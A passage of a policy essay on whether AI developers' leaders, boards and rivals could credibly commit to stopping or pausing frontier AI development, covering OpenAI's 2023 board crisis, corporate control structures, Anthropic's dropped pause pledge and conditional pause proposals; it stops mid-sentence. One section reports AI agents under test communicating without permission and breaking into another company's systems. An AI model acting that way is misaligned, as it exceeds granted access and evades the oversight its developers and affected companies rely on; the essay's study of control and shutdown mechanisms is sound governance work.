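OpenAI's recent statements give the promise little support. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles, none of which involves standing down. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further, and he reserved the right to change the principles. In June, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that named these five principles as the ones guiding its work. Altman didn't repeal the Charter, so Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* goes slightly too far in calling the new approach a 180-degree shift. But OpenAI often revises its commitments. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company eventually dropped the word "safely" from the statement.

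In September 2026 the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the clause and to describe how it was preparing to carry it out. OpenAI has never announced that any project met the condition, and no rival is known to have asked it to stand down. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, would be the obvious rival to make such a request, but OpenAI could reject it on any of the grounds above.

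### November 2023

If OpenAI's leaders decided to honor the promise, they would still need other people to go along with it. The best evidence on this comes from the five days when OpenAI's board tried to replace its chief executive.

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six members made the decision; the other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On paper, few boards have had more freedom to act. The board governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, and it had no duty to maximize investors' returns. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

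Over the weekend the directors approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. He declined. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, later testified that he didn't know which side had first proposed the merger and that he had been unhappy with the idea. This is the closest OpenAI has come to joining forces with a safety-minded rival, although there is no sign that the directors invoked the Charter's clause. Amodei's refusal also exposed a practical gap in the clause, since OpenAI can assist another company only if that company wants the assistance.

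Late on Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it too. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". By late Tuesday the directors had agreed to Altman's return under a new board, and only one of them, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat.

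Microsoft didn't need a vote to block Altman's dismissal. According to Semafor, it did so by threatening to hire him and anyone who wanted to join him. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* adds that Microsoft controlled infrastructure OpenAI depended on and had contracts that kept OpenAI from working with Microsoft's rivals.

This did not quite test a promise to stop, because the directors weren't asking anyone to stop work. They had dismissed a popular boss with little explanation, just before employees were due to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A board that could show its staff a dangerous model might keep many of them, especially now that so many AI employees say they want a slowdown. But it would face the same threat, because any rival with enough chips could offer to hire its staff, as Microsoft did.

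### Borrowed power

The directors had the kind of authority that a leader holds only while investors, staff or a parent company continue to grant it. The board could lawfully dismiss Altman, but it could not make people work for his successor.

Altman's power also depended on other people's support, so a bargain with him alone might not have bound the company. Staff and investors backed him against the board when he wanted to carry on building the company that made their shares valuable. If he had ordered the company to stop, the staff might have gone to Microsoft without him.

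The developers differ in who lends this power and how easily the lenders can take it back.

| Developer | Who controls the board | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors | Public benefit corporation |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses most directors; founders hold 50.1% of votes on most matters | Public benefit corporation, listed |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent, where two founders hold just over half the votes | Part of an ordinary listed company |
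| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Part of an ordinary company |

OpenAI has the strongest written provisions for a stop. Under the California agreement, its directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement does not mention halting training. The committee's right to approve the company's actions on safety and security might cover training, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets that right.

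The foundation could also appoint company directors who favored a stop, but it would be replacing members of its own board. In *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley observes that the two boards were identical except for Zico Kolter, the professor who chairs the safety committee. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set a one-year deadline for the foundation to have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board. A month before that deadline, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet named the second. It also found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The California agreement gives the foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but not the sole power to remove them, which leaves open whether shareholders could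 dismiss a board that ordered a stop.

At Anthropic, the trust and the founders could block each other. Directors chosen by the trust could vote to stop, but the founders run the company, and staff might side with them, as OpenAI's staff sided with its chief executive in 2023. The law would allow the directors to stop but wouldn't require it, because directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Members of the public can't sue if the directors strike that balance badly, but shareholders can if they hold enough shares, which since Anthropic's listing has meant $2 million worth.

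Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares. A fall in the share price would cut the value of employees' pay and make it harder to raise money for computing contracts. A listed company must also disclose major agreements, so Anthropic could hardly sign a secret deal to stop development.

Google DeepMind has little power to make a bargain on its own. Its leaders spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, and the talks ended in 2021 without one. The laboratory's leaders can recommend a stop, but only Alphabet can commit to one. One advantage of bargaining with Alphabet is that it could survive a long stop more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it earns most of its money from advertising and other established products.

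Musk controls the decision at xAI, and he has long held a large majority of the votes in SpaceX. The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) compared xAI's structure to OpenAI's public benefit corporation, but xAI had given up its public benefit status in 2024. A counterparty would need fewer signatures at xAI than anywhere else, but would have less protection if Musk changed his mind. In March 2023 he both incorporated xAI and signed a public call for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems.

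### Would a frightened board stop?

Some people think this structure matters less than what the directors believe. They imagine that an AI system has tried and failed to seize critical infrastructure, and the head of Google DeepMind then convinces Alphabet's board that the next training run will almost certainly kill everyone. In that scenario, the directors would cancel the run whatever their rivals did, because otherwise they and their families would die too.

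This is hard to dispute if catastrophe is nearly certain. Most directors would surely choose to live, though one might conceivably regard machines as acceptable successors to humanity. Elon Musk says that Larry Page, one of Alphabet's two controlling founders, once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first, but Musk is a competitor and the two men fell out. The law would not stop directors from choosing survival. Delaware courts seldom overrule informed directors who can link a decision to the company's interests, and these directors could argue that shareholders cannot profit if they are dead.

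The argument weakens quickly at lower probabilities. Suppose the directors see a 10% chance that their own training run kills everyone, and an 8% chance that a rival's will if Alphabet stops. Stopping reduces their risk of dying by two percentage points and could cost shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars. If the rival is equally dangerous, stopping reduces the risk only if it persuades the rival to stop too. The board therefore needs a bargain with rivals when it is worried but unsure, which is the situation it is likely to face.

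The warning also has to reach the directors in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI engineers noticed in May 2026 that AI agents under test were communicating without permission, but did not understand how serious this was until an audit in July. By then the agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI later paused some of its training, so a company doesn't need near certainty to stop for a while. But it paused only after the break-in, and a board that waited for comparable proof that a system was lethal would act too late.

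### A stop that somebody has used

In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a way to judge whether anyone in a company could really stop it. They define control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, provided that person has something to lose by failing to act. They separate this institutional control from technical control, which is whether the system can be stopped at all. Stopping a system requires both a working shutdown switch and someone with the authority to press it.

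A company that claims to have such control should be able to name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, provide a number that outsiders can measure, and identify a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested one, the company should say so. Authority to request a delay or recommend a stop doesn't count as such control.

OpenAI's safety committee comes closer to passing than one might expect. Kolter is a named person, the California agreement is dated, and he has said in court how many times the committee asked for a delay. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that on two occasions the committee "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and reports that he said nobody had pushed back. But requests that nobody resisted reveal little about what would happen if the chief executive refused. Both requests also concerned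 releases, and a company can delay releasing one model while it trains the next.

The paper's remedy is a supervisor inside each developer, paid from a pooled fund that an independent body would run. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive and could block training runs above a set amount of compute, releases above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The paper bases this proposal largely on analogies with older safeguards such as bank supervision, and concedes that neither the analogies nor the theory proves the scheme would work. Three of its authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

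The paper acknowledges that a contract has limits, since a company that would lose years of work by stopping could withdraw from the agreement, restructure, or move the work to a country where the contract has no force. It calls for investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business with the company until a law can replace the contract. In effect, those whose support gives the company's leader power would have to agree in advance not to withdraw it if the leader obeys the stop.

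### What a counterparty would need to see signed

Anyone paying for a promise to stop should want a document much narrower than the Charter. It would list the training runs that must end, set the date or measurable trigger for ending them, and name an outsider to decide whether the trigger has occurred. The board should approve the deal by a recorded vote, since a chief executive's signature would not be enough. Whoever can replace the board should also sign, and promise not to dismiss directors for keeping to the deal. Those signers would be the foundation at OpenAI, along with any shareholders who turn out to have the power to remove directors; the trustees and the founders at Anthropic; Alphabet's board, Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google DeepMind; and SpaceX's board and Musk at xAI.

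A later board might still try to get out of the promise, and Delaware courts have refused to enforce some contracts that prevent future directors from using their own judgment. A safer course is to write the limit into the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. The company would also issue a special share to an independent trustee, whose consent it would need to remove the limit. OpenAI's foundation already holds shares of this kind, which give it a veto over changes to the company's mission.

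Some parties outside OpenAI would also have to sign the agreement. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, so it could continue much of the work if OpenAI alone agreed to stop. Cloud providers would have to refuse computing power for the forbidden training runs. Employees would mostly remain free to join a competitor, but the buyer could spread their payments over several years and end them for anyone who leaves to build the same thing elsewhere.

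Before paying the first installment, the counterparty should ask for a test shutdown. The person named in the contract would order a large training run to stop while independent observers watched, and the run would stay stopped for a week. If the chief executive, a controlling shareholder or a cloud provider could restart it during that week without the trustee's consent, that party would also need to sign the contract.

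## A private pact among the chief executives

The chief executives can't bind their companies alone, but they are well placed to start a bargain. In *An easy coordination problem?*, a short post from April, Katja Grace (2026) of the research group AI Impacts asks why they haven't started one. She names four leaders who say AI is a huge and imminent danger: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

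Grace accepts that an ordinary person could do little about an arms race, but these four are rich, powerful and clever. Between them they have a reputation for finishing complex projects faster than anyone thought possible, a rare gift for managing people, and a world team title in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. If they agreed that they wanted to pause, she thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to enforce a pause. They would also need the cooperation of China's leader, but she suggests that they could reach him and offer him something he wants. She suspects that they aren't really trying.

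Events have since confirmed part of her argument. On 12 September the four biggest laboratories set aside years of feuds and endorsed a slower pace after nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Getting near China's leadership is also possible. Musk was with President Trump on a diplomatic trip to China, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

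The chief executives could easily talk to one another, but no mutual pause followed. OpenAI paused some work in September and Anthropic later delayed a training run, but each company made its own decision. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman complained in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

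The simplest explanation is that the leaders don't want the pause Grace has in mind. On the same day, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman and Brockman wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. Grace's reasoning starts from the premise that four leaders have decided to pause, but at least two of them have decided against it.

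### Replies to Grace

Readers of the post gave several reasons why the leaders might not reach that decision or might be unable to carry it out. One is that most of them hold power that depends on other people, and they might lose it if progress stopped. Hassabis's case shows how quickly the people needed for a pact can change. He stopped running Google DeepMind four months after Grace's post and became its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory day to day and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Bonk (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. A pact today would therefore need the agreement of Pichai, who isn't one of Grace's four.

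Musk has more power of his own, although he too needs investors in the long run. Radford Neal, commenting on *AI #132 Part 2* by Zvi (2025), thought it fairly good news that Musk controls xAI and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. He reasoned that neither man wants to die, so either might stop in a crisis, whereas no one person can change the decision in a corporate bureaucracy. This is a reason to seek out leaders with real control, but their control helps only if they recognize the crisis in time.

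Another reply is that people don't reach these jobs unless they are devoted to progress, so stopping would mean acting against the trait that got them there. Altman partly admits this in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), where he wrote that limits on superintelligence were "not a natural position for me" and that he loved technological acceleration but loved people more. Such statements are easy to make. The pauses of 2026 are better evidence against the reply in its extreme form, because a person who could not bear to slow down would not have ordered them. But they lasted only weeks, and a leader who accepted a pause that short might still be unwilling to stop for years.

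A more cynical explanation is that the leaders don't mean what they say. Startups routinely exaggerate, and an investor who hears that a product could destroy the world may conclude mainly that it is powerful. We can test this explanation by looking at what the leaders have given up. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long and expensive first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees, though smaller-scale research continues.

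Advertising would have cost less than the delays. But both companies had other reasons for caution. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Amodei wanted time partly to improve the security of Anthropic's model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Any company would want to protect such valuable property. So the delays suggest that the leaders take some dangers seriously, but not necessarily that they fear extinction.

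The leaders could also be sincere but mistaken. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks of building AI very small, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes the risks can be made so small, or of how Anthropic would discover in time that it was wrong. Zvi presumes that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if every relevant party joined. If so, better diplomacy among the four would not produce a full pause.

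Overconfidence can also prevent a deal that would be good for everyone, as it sometimes does before a war. Suppose three equally strong rivals each believe they have a 60% chance of winning. Their chances add up to 180%, so an equal share of the prize looks to each of them like a loss. If racing also carries a risk *r* of destroying the prize, each values the race at 0.6(1 − *r*) of it. Together they will want no more than there is to share only if

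1.8(1 − *r*) ≤ 1

which requires a risk of at least 44%. With realistic expectations of one third each, any risk at all would leave room for a deal. None of the four is known to have published his own odds of winning, so nobody can say how much of the difficulty this explains. The calculation also leaves out the value the rivals put on their own lives, which would make a deal easier.

Finally, Musk has already made one deal with Altman. He put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and later accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that the court dismissed his claims in May because he had sued too late. The verdict didn't settle who had behaved badly, and Musk said he would appeal. At trial, Musk's lawyer cited former OpenAI executive Mira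 Murati, who had said Altman told different people opposite things. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

Less than four months after the verdict, Musk and Altman were both calling for a slower pace, so their feud didn't keep them from agreeing in public. But a pause would expose each man to much more harm than a joint statement if the other were lying. Inspections could replace some of the missing trust, but inspectors would need access to the secrets each company least wants its rivals to see. Musk, the leader who could most easily commit his company, has particular reason to demand such inspections.

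### Whether to bargain with them at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think policymakers should not build a plan around the chief executives' consent. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the book's website, they argue that the right plan is probably one the companies will loudly oppose. They write that a plan in which humanity's survival depends on Altman saying yes "is no plan at all".

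They conclude from public reports and their own dealings with the heads of the leading laboratories that these executives, as of 2025, don't seem honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with. They also think the executives have too little power to be useful, because OpenAI could replace Altman and other developers could replace OpenAI. They want a globally coordinated halt instead. In their view, governments designing one would need advice from people who understand chips, data centers and the monitoring of foreign powers, and people who train AI models should have no veto.

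They make one exception, for Hassabis. If a government really needs a laboratory head's help, they consider him the least bad choice because he is the only one they have seen consistently keep his word. They have low confidence in this view, and he has since left the job that made his word valuable.

The best answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that bargaining with someone doesn't have to give that person a veto. Prosecutors regularly make deals with defendants they consider dishonest. A defendant who refuses goes to trial, and one who accepts gets the benefit only by doing what the agreement requires. A government could likewise announce that a halt will become law in a year, and offer better terms to any company that stops now and opens its data centers to inspectors. If Altman refused, OpenAI would get worse terms and the halt would go ahead anyway.

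Such a deal could save months, and it might weaken the companies' opposition to the law. It would also bring in engineers who know where the chips are and how someone might hide a training run. The companies would try to use the negotiations to weaken the rules, and a government that knew less than they did might not notice. The government could still negotiate, but it would have good reason to include independent experts.

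The prosecutor's method works only for a government that is prepared to go to trial. In September 2026, Huamani and Chan listed pushback from President Trump, competition and profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). A private pact without government backing would depend much more on the signatories' characters, and on that point the warning from Yudkowsky and Soares is hard to answer. Amodei also says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

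### One leader's odds

Another approach is to persuade each leader that the race is a bad gamble for them personally. *Letter to Heads of AI labs* is an open letter addressed to Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and other founders. Its author estimates, as of October 2025, what a laboratory head should expect by 2030:

| Outcome by 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligence | 25% |
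| … and humanity goes extinct | 7.5% |
| … and the reader becomes permanent world dictator | 3.3% |
| … and somebody else becomes permanent world dictator | 6.7% |
| … and something unforeseen happens | 7.5% |
| No superintelligence, and the race continues | 50% |
| No superintelligence, and AI progress stalls | 25% |

The author estimates that superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing extinction and a 40% chance of leading to a dictatorship, and that the reader has a one-in-three chance of being the dictator. Since 7.5% is more than 3.3%, the author would refuse the gamble. The author calls all these numbers guesswork and urges readers to substitute their own.

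The comparison of 7.5% with 3.3% settles nothing by itself, because it leaves out how much the reader cares about each outcome. On these two outcomes alone, racing pays if

3.3% × value of winning ≥ 7.5% × cost of extinction

so winning must be worth about 2.3 times what extinction costs, with both measured against life going on as it is. That is the attitude of someone who would press a button with a 31% chance of making them ruler of the world and a 69% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find this monstrous, but the arithmetic can't prove them right to somebody who wants power that badly.

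The 25% chance of superintelligence multiplies both sides of the ratio and cancels out, so arguments about when superintelligence will arrive don't change the ratio. According to the letter, surviving to 2030 may only mean facing the same gamble again. Repeating the gamble raises the total risk of extinction, but if the odds stay the same, it raises the total chance of winning in proportion.

The risk estimate matters much more. If a leader thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance of causing extinction instead of 30%, and changes nothing else, the 7.5% falls to 1.25%. Winning then needs to be only about 0.4 times as good as extinction is bad. The two probabilities are equal when the risk estimate is about 13%. A leader who agrees with Amodei that care can make the risk very small could read the letter, substitute their own estimate and decide to keep building.

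The list of outcomes also omits the future these leaders say they want, in which superintelligence cures diseases, makes people rich and leaves nobody in charge of the world. That future could only fall under the 7.5% for unforeseen outcomes. If a leader counted the entire 7.5% as this good future, and considered it as good as extinction is bad, it would exactly cancel the extinction risk.

Wealth can change the result even for someone who never wins. In the letter, the reader has a 25% chance of becoming a trillionaire while the race continues and a 15% chance of having hundreds of billions if progress stalls, for a total 40% chance of an enormous fortune. If winning is exactly as good as extinction is bad, racing loses by 4.2 percentage points (7.5 minus 3.3). A 40% chance of a fortune makes up the difference if the fortune is about a tenth as good as extinction is bad. To value it that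 highly, the leader would have to be willing to accept a 10% risk of everyone dying in exchange for certain riches. That is a lot to ask of someone who is already a billionaire, though perhaps less of an ambitious employee who isn't rich.

The largest change comes from considering what happens if the leader quits. A reader of the letter pointed out that quitting would eliminate the leader's chance of becoming dictator, but would not obviously do much to prevent extinction. The author replied that a former laboratory head could warn their whole network, campaign in public and run for office to win a pause, but admitted having no detailed plan. The next table compares a pact that stops everyone with a resignation that stops one company. The 5% risk in its second row and the effects of resigning alone are illustrative.

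| If the leader stops | Extinction risk avoided | Chance of winning given up | Value of winning at which racing breaks even (extinction costs 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else stops too | 7.5 points | 3.3 points | 2.3 |
| Everyone else stops too, but the risk from superintelligence is 5% | 1.25 points | 3.3 points | 0.4 |
| Others carry on almost as before | 0.5 points | 3.3 points | 0.15 |
| Others carry on, and are less careful | −1 point | 3.3 points | Racing pays even if winning is worth nothing |

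The letter is an appeal for one person to quit, but its odds are a much better argument for a pact. The last row describes a leader who believes their own company is the careful one. Amodei says he founded Anthropic on the theory that it could reduce the overall risk compared with a world without it. Someone who thinks this way might build a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone if the only alternative were a rival's system that was certain to, but a pact would add the option of nobody building one.

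### What each leader might accept

For a leader who cares mainly about survival, the most valuable offer is a verified stop by every rival that could build the same thing, and money can't replace that. A leader who thinks the risk is already small needs evidence before any offer will look attractive. Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. A negotiator could therefore ask him to agree in advance which experimental results would change his mind, and who would judge them.

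Legacy is a more promising motive than it may sound. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he would expect a long stop to result in many deaths. A pact would be easier for him to accept if it exempted medical research with existing models and guaranteed it plenty of computing power. He already believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Altman might value public credit for limiting superintelligence, and his rivals would give up almost nothing by granting it.

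Leaders who care about control may want to rule or only to prevent someone else from ruling. Yudkowsky and Soares have heard of people who started frontier companies because Hassabis frightened them. For a leader with that fear, a universal stop also removes the 6.7% chance of living under another person's dictatorship. If such a dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction, racing is worthwhile only if winning would be at least about 3.3 times as good as extinction would be bad. If work later resumed, a seat in a joint project, with a veto over its most dangerous steps, would address the same fear. It would not satisfy a leader who wanted to rule alone and valued half the world much less than half as much as the whole.

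Cash is probably the weakest offer to the leaders. Musk is the richest man in the world, and the damages he sought from OpenAI's leaders would have gone to its nonprofit. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares. A pact that let the companies keep selling their existing models would also preserve much of the leaders' wealth. Any additional cash would be more useful if offered to the employees and investors who could otherwise overrule a leader who signed.

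## Promises to pause if everyone else does

A leader who won't stop alone can still promise to stop if the others do. This promise seems easy to make, because it requires nothing unless everybody joins, and several AI leaders have come close to making it.

Demis Hassabis changed his position the most. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter "was not heeded", according to the institute's *Statement* (2026). Hassabis, Altman and Amodei refused to sign it. Hassabis objected that only the signatories would have stopped, while the whole world, including China, needed to, and he asked who would have monitored the pause. He also warned that chips and data centers would keep improving. After a ten-year moratorium, he said, a gifted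 programmer might own a home computer as powerful as a data center, and the race would be open to anybody, whereas today it has only a few leaders, who all know each other.

By January 2026 he had softened his position. Asked at Davos, the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum, he said he thought he would support a pause if every company and every country joined. That condition resolves his complaint that only the signatories would stop. It doesn't settle who would monitor the pause, and chips would keep improving even if every developer kept its word.

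The chips matter more the longer a pause lasts. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $840 million after six months and about $31 million after ten years. Only a handful of companies can spend $840 million on one run, but thousands could spend $31 million. So the objection is strong against the ten-year moratorium Hassabis imagined and weak against the six-month pause he declined to support.

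Developers would come out of even a short pause with more machines, because construction of their data centers would continue. The parties could deal with this by limiting the size of the first training runs after the pause. A long moratorium would need something stronger, such as limits on chip production or a later end date for newcomers than for inspected companies. A lone programmer would be a danger mainly if the moratorium ended for everyone on the same day.

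### Davos, and the demand that followed

Hassabis and Amodei also shared a stage at Davos. According to the World Economic Forum's machine-generated transcript, Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination. He expected AI to match people at everything in five to ten years. Amodei thought it might take one or two years, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline, and asked why they couldn't slow down to match it. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him he could just slow down.

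Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. His solution was to stop selling them chips. The competition would then be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out".

An export ban is attractive here because nobody needs a promise from a rival that lacks the chips to compete. But China makes some chips of its own, and Amodei and Hassabis would still have had to deal with OpenAI, xAI and Meta. Slowing from Amodei's timeline to Hassabis's would also mean a delay of three to nine years, long enough for improving chips to become a serious problem. Neither man said what he would agree to.

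Campaigners tried to turn such remarks into commitments. The protest group Stop The AI Race (2026) had made a conditional pause its main demand outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, and it counted Hassabis's answer at Davos as openness to the idea. Campbell (2026) reports in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* that dozens of protesters took the demand to the three companies on 21 March 2026. Another march followed in July. Sloan (2026) says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined because the demand was so elegant. Under it, the head of every major laboratory must publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same.

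The demand is clever because it takes away the usual excuse for not pausing, which is that only competition prevents it. A leader who says this has no obvious reason to refuse, and refusing would show that they have other reasons for continuing.

However, a complete set of these promises might change nothing. If each of five leaders promises to pause once the other four have paused, all five can keep building without breaking their word, since nobody has to pause first. The promise has to depend on something the others can do without pausing, such as signing the same promise by a certain date. Michael Trazzi, of Stop The AI Race, told reporters he thought "we can enforce" the conditional pause once everyone had agreed to it, but Amodei wanted to know that an agreement was enforceable before he relied on it.

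### The pledge Anthropic gave up

Anthropic once made a stronger promise than the one the protesters wanted, because it applied regardless of what competitors did. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fall behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the pledge covered releasing models as well as developing them.

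Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The main reason the policy gives is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

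Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The US government had done little, and probably no single company could have achieved the strongest security the policy might have required.

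These points about the old pledge are fair, and they count against a conditional one. If Anthropic's own staff can't agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, five competitors are unlikely to agree, so a pact should start on a date or an event that nobody can dispute.

Anthropic gave up the promise before it ever had to pause. The company admitted that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, having to pause while careless rivals advanced. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but gives it credit for breaking them openly rather than silently just before a release.

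An appendix to the new policy contains two narrower promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the most likely situation and the one in which a pause would be hardest to arrange by other means.

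Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. By the end of May it had issued version 3.3 of its policy, the fourth version in just over three months. The changes after February were minor, but a rival deciding whether to rely on the policy would notice that Anthropic's board can rewrite it after only consulting the company's trust.

### Wanting the option to slow down

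In June, both Anthropic and OpenAI said that the world should be able to slow AI development. In Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warn that AI systems may soon be able to design their own successors. They wrote that if there were systems for checking on other developers, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of an industrywide pause and promised to research how one could work. Fortune (2026) overstated this position by describing it as urging such a pause.

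Favaro and Clark acknowledged that the conditions for a credible pause were missing. An agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to take part, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They think verification is harder than it was for earlier weapons treaties, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment that has many other purposes.

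Four days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) proposed an international organization that could, among other things, slow frontier development "when needed". Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. They didn't say OpenAI itself would slow down, and the first goal they listed for the company was to build an automated AI researcher. The Decoder, a technology news site, found this combination somewhat awkward. Their defense is that making AI safe is a difficult research problem that people will need AI's help to solve. If Altman and Pachocki are right, a pause on building better AI researchers would slow safety research as well. Safety work could continue with existing models during a pause, but they seem to think better ones will be necessary.

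The table sets out what the statements of 2026 specify.

| Statement | Who else must act | What starts it | Who checks | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January | Every company and country | Everyone joining | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's policy, February | All competitors with highly capable models | Strong evidence that they are careful | Anthropic | When Anthropic is as careful as they are |
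| Anthropic's essay, June | Developers at or near the frontier | Others verifiably slowing or pausing | Systems that don't exist yet | Not stated |
| Altman and Pachocki, June | "The world" | "When needed" | A future international organization | Not stated |

The statements are too vague for another company to accept as offers. None gives a list of companies, a length for the pause, or an expiry date, so it is hard to tell even when one has lapsed. If Google had accepted Anthropic's statement in June, neither company would have known what it had to do next. Anthropic said that month that it expected to join a verified pause. By the end of November, Amodei was calling a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. This broke no promise, because Anthropic had only stated an expectation.

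### A promise that a rival could accept

A developer that wanted to make a real offer could publish something like this:

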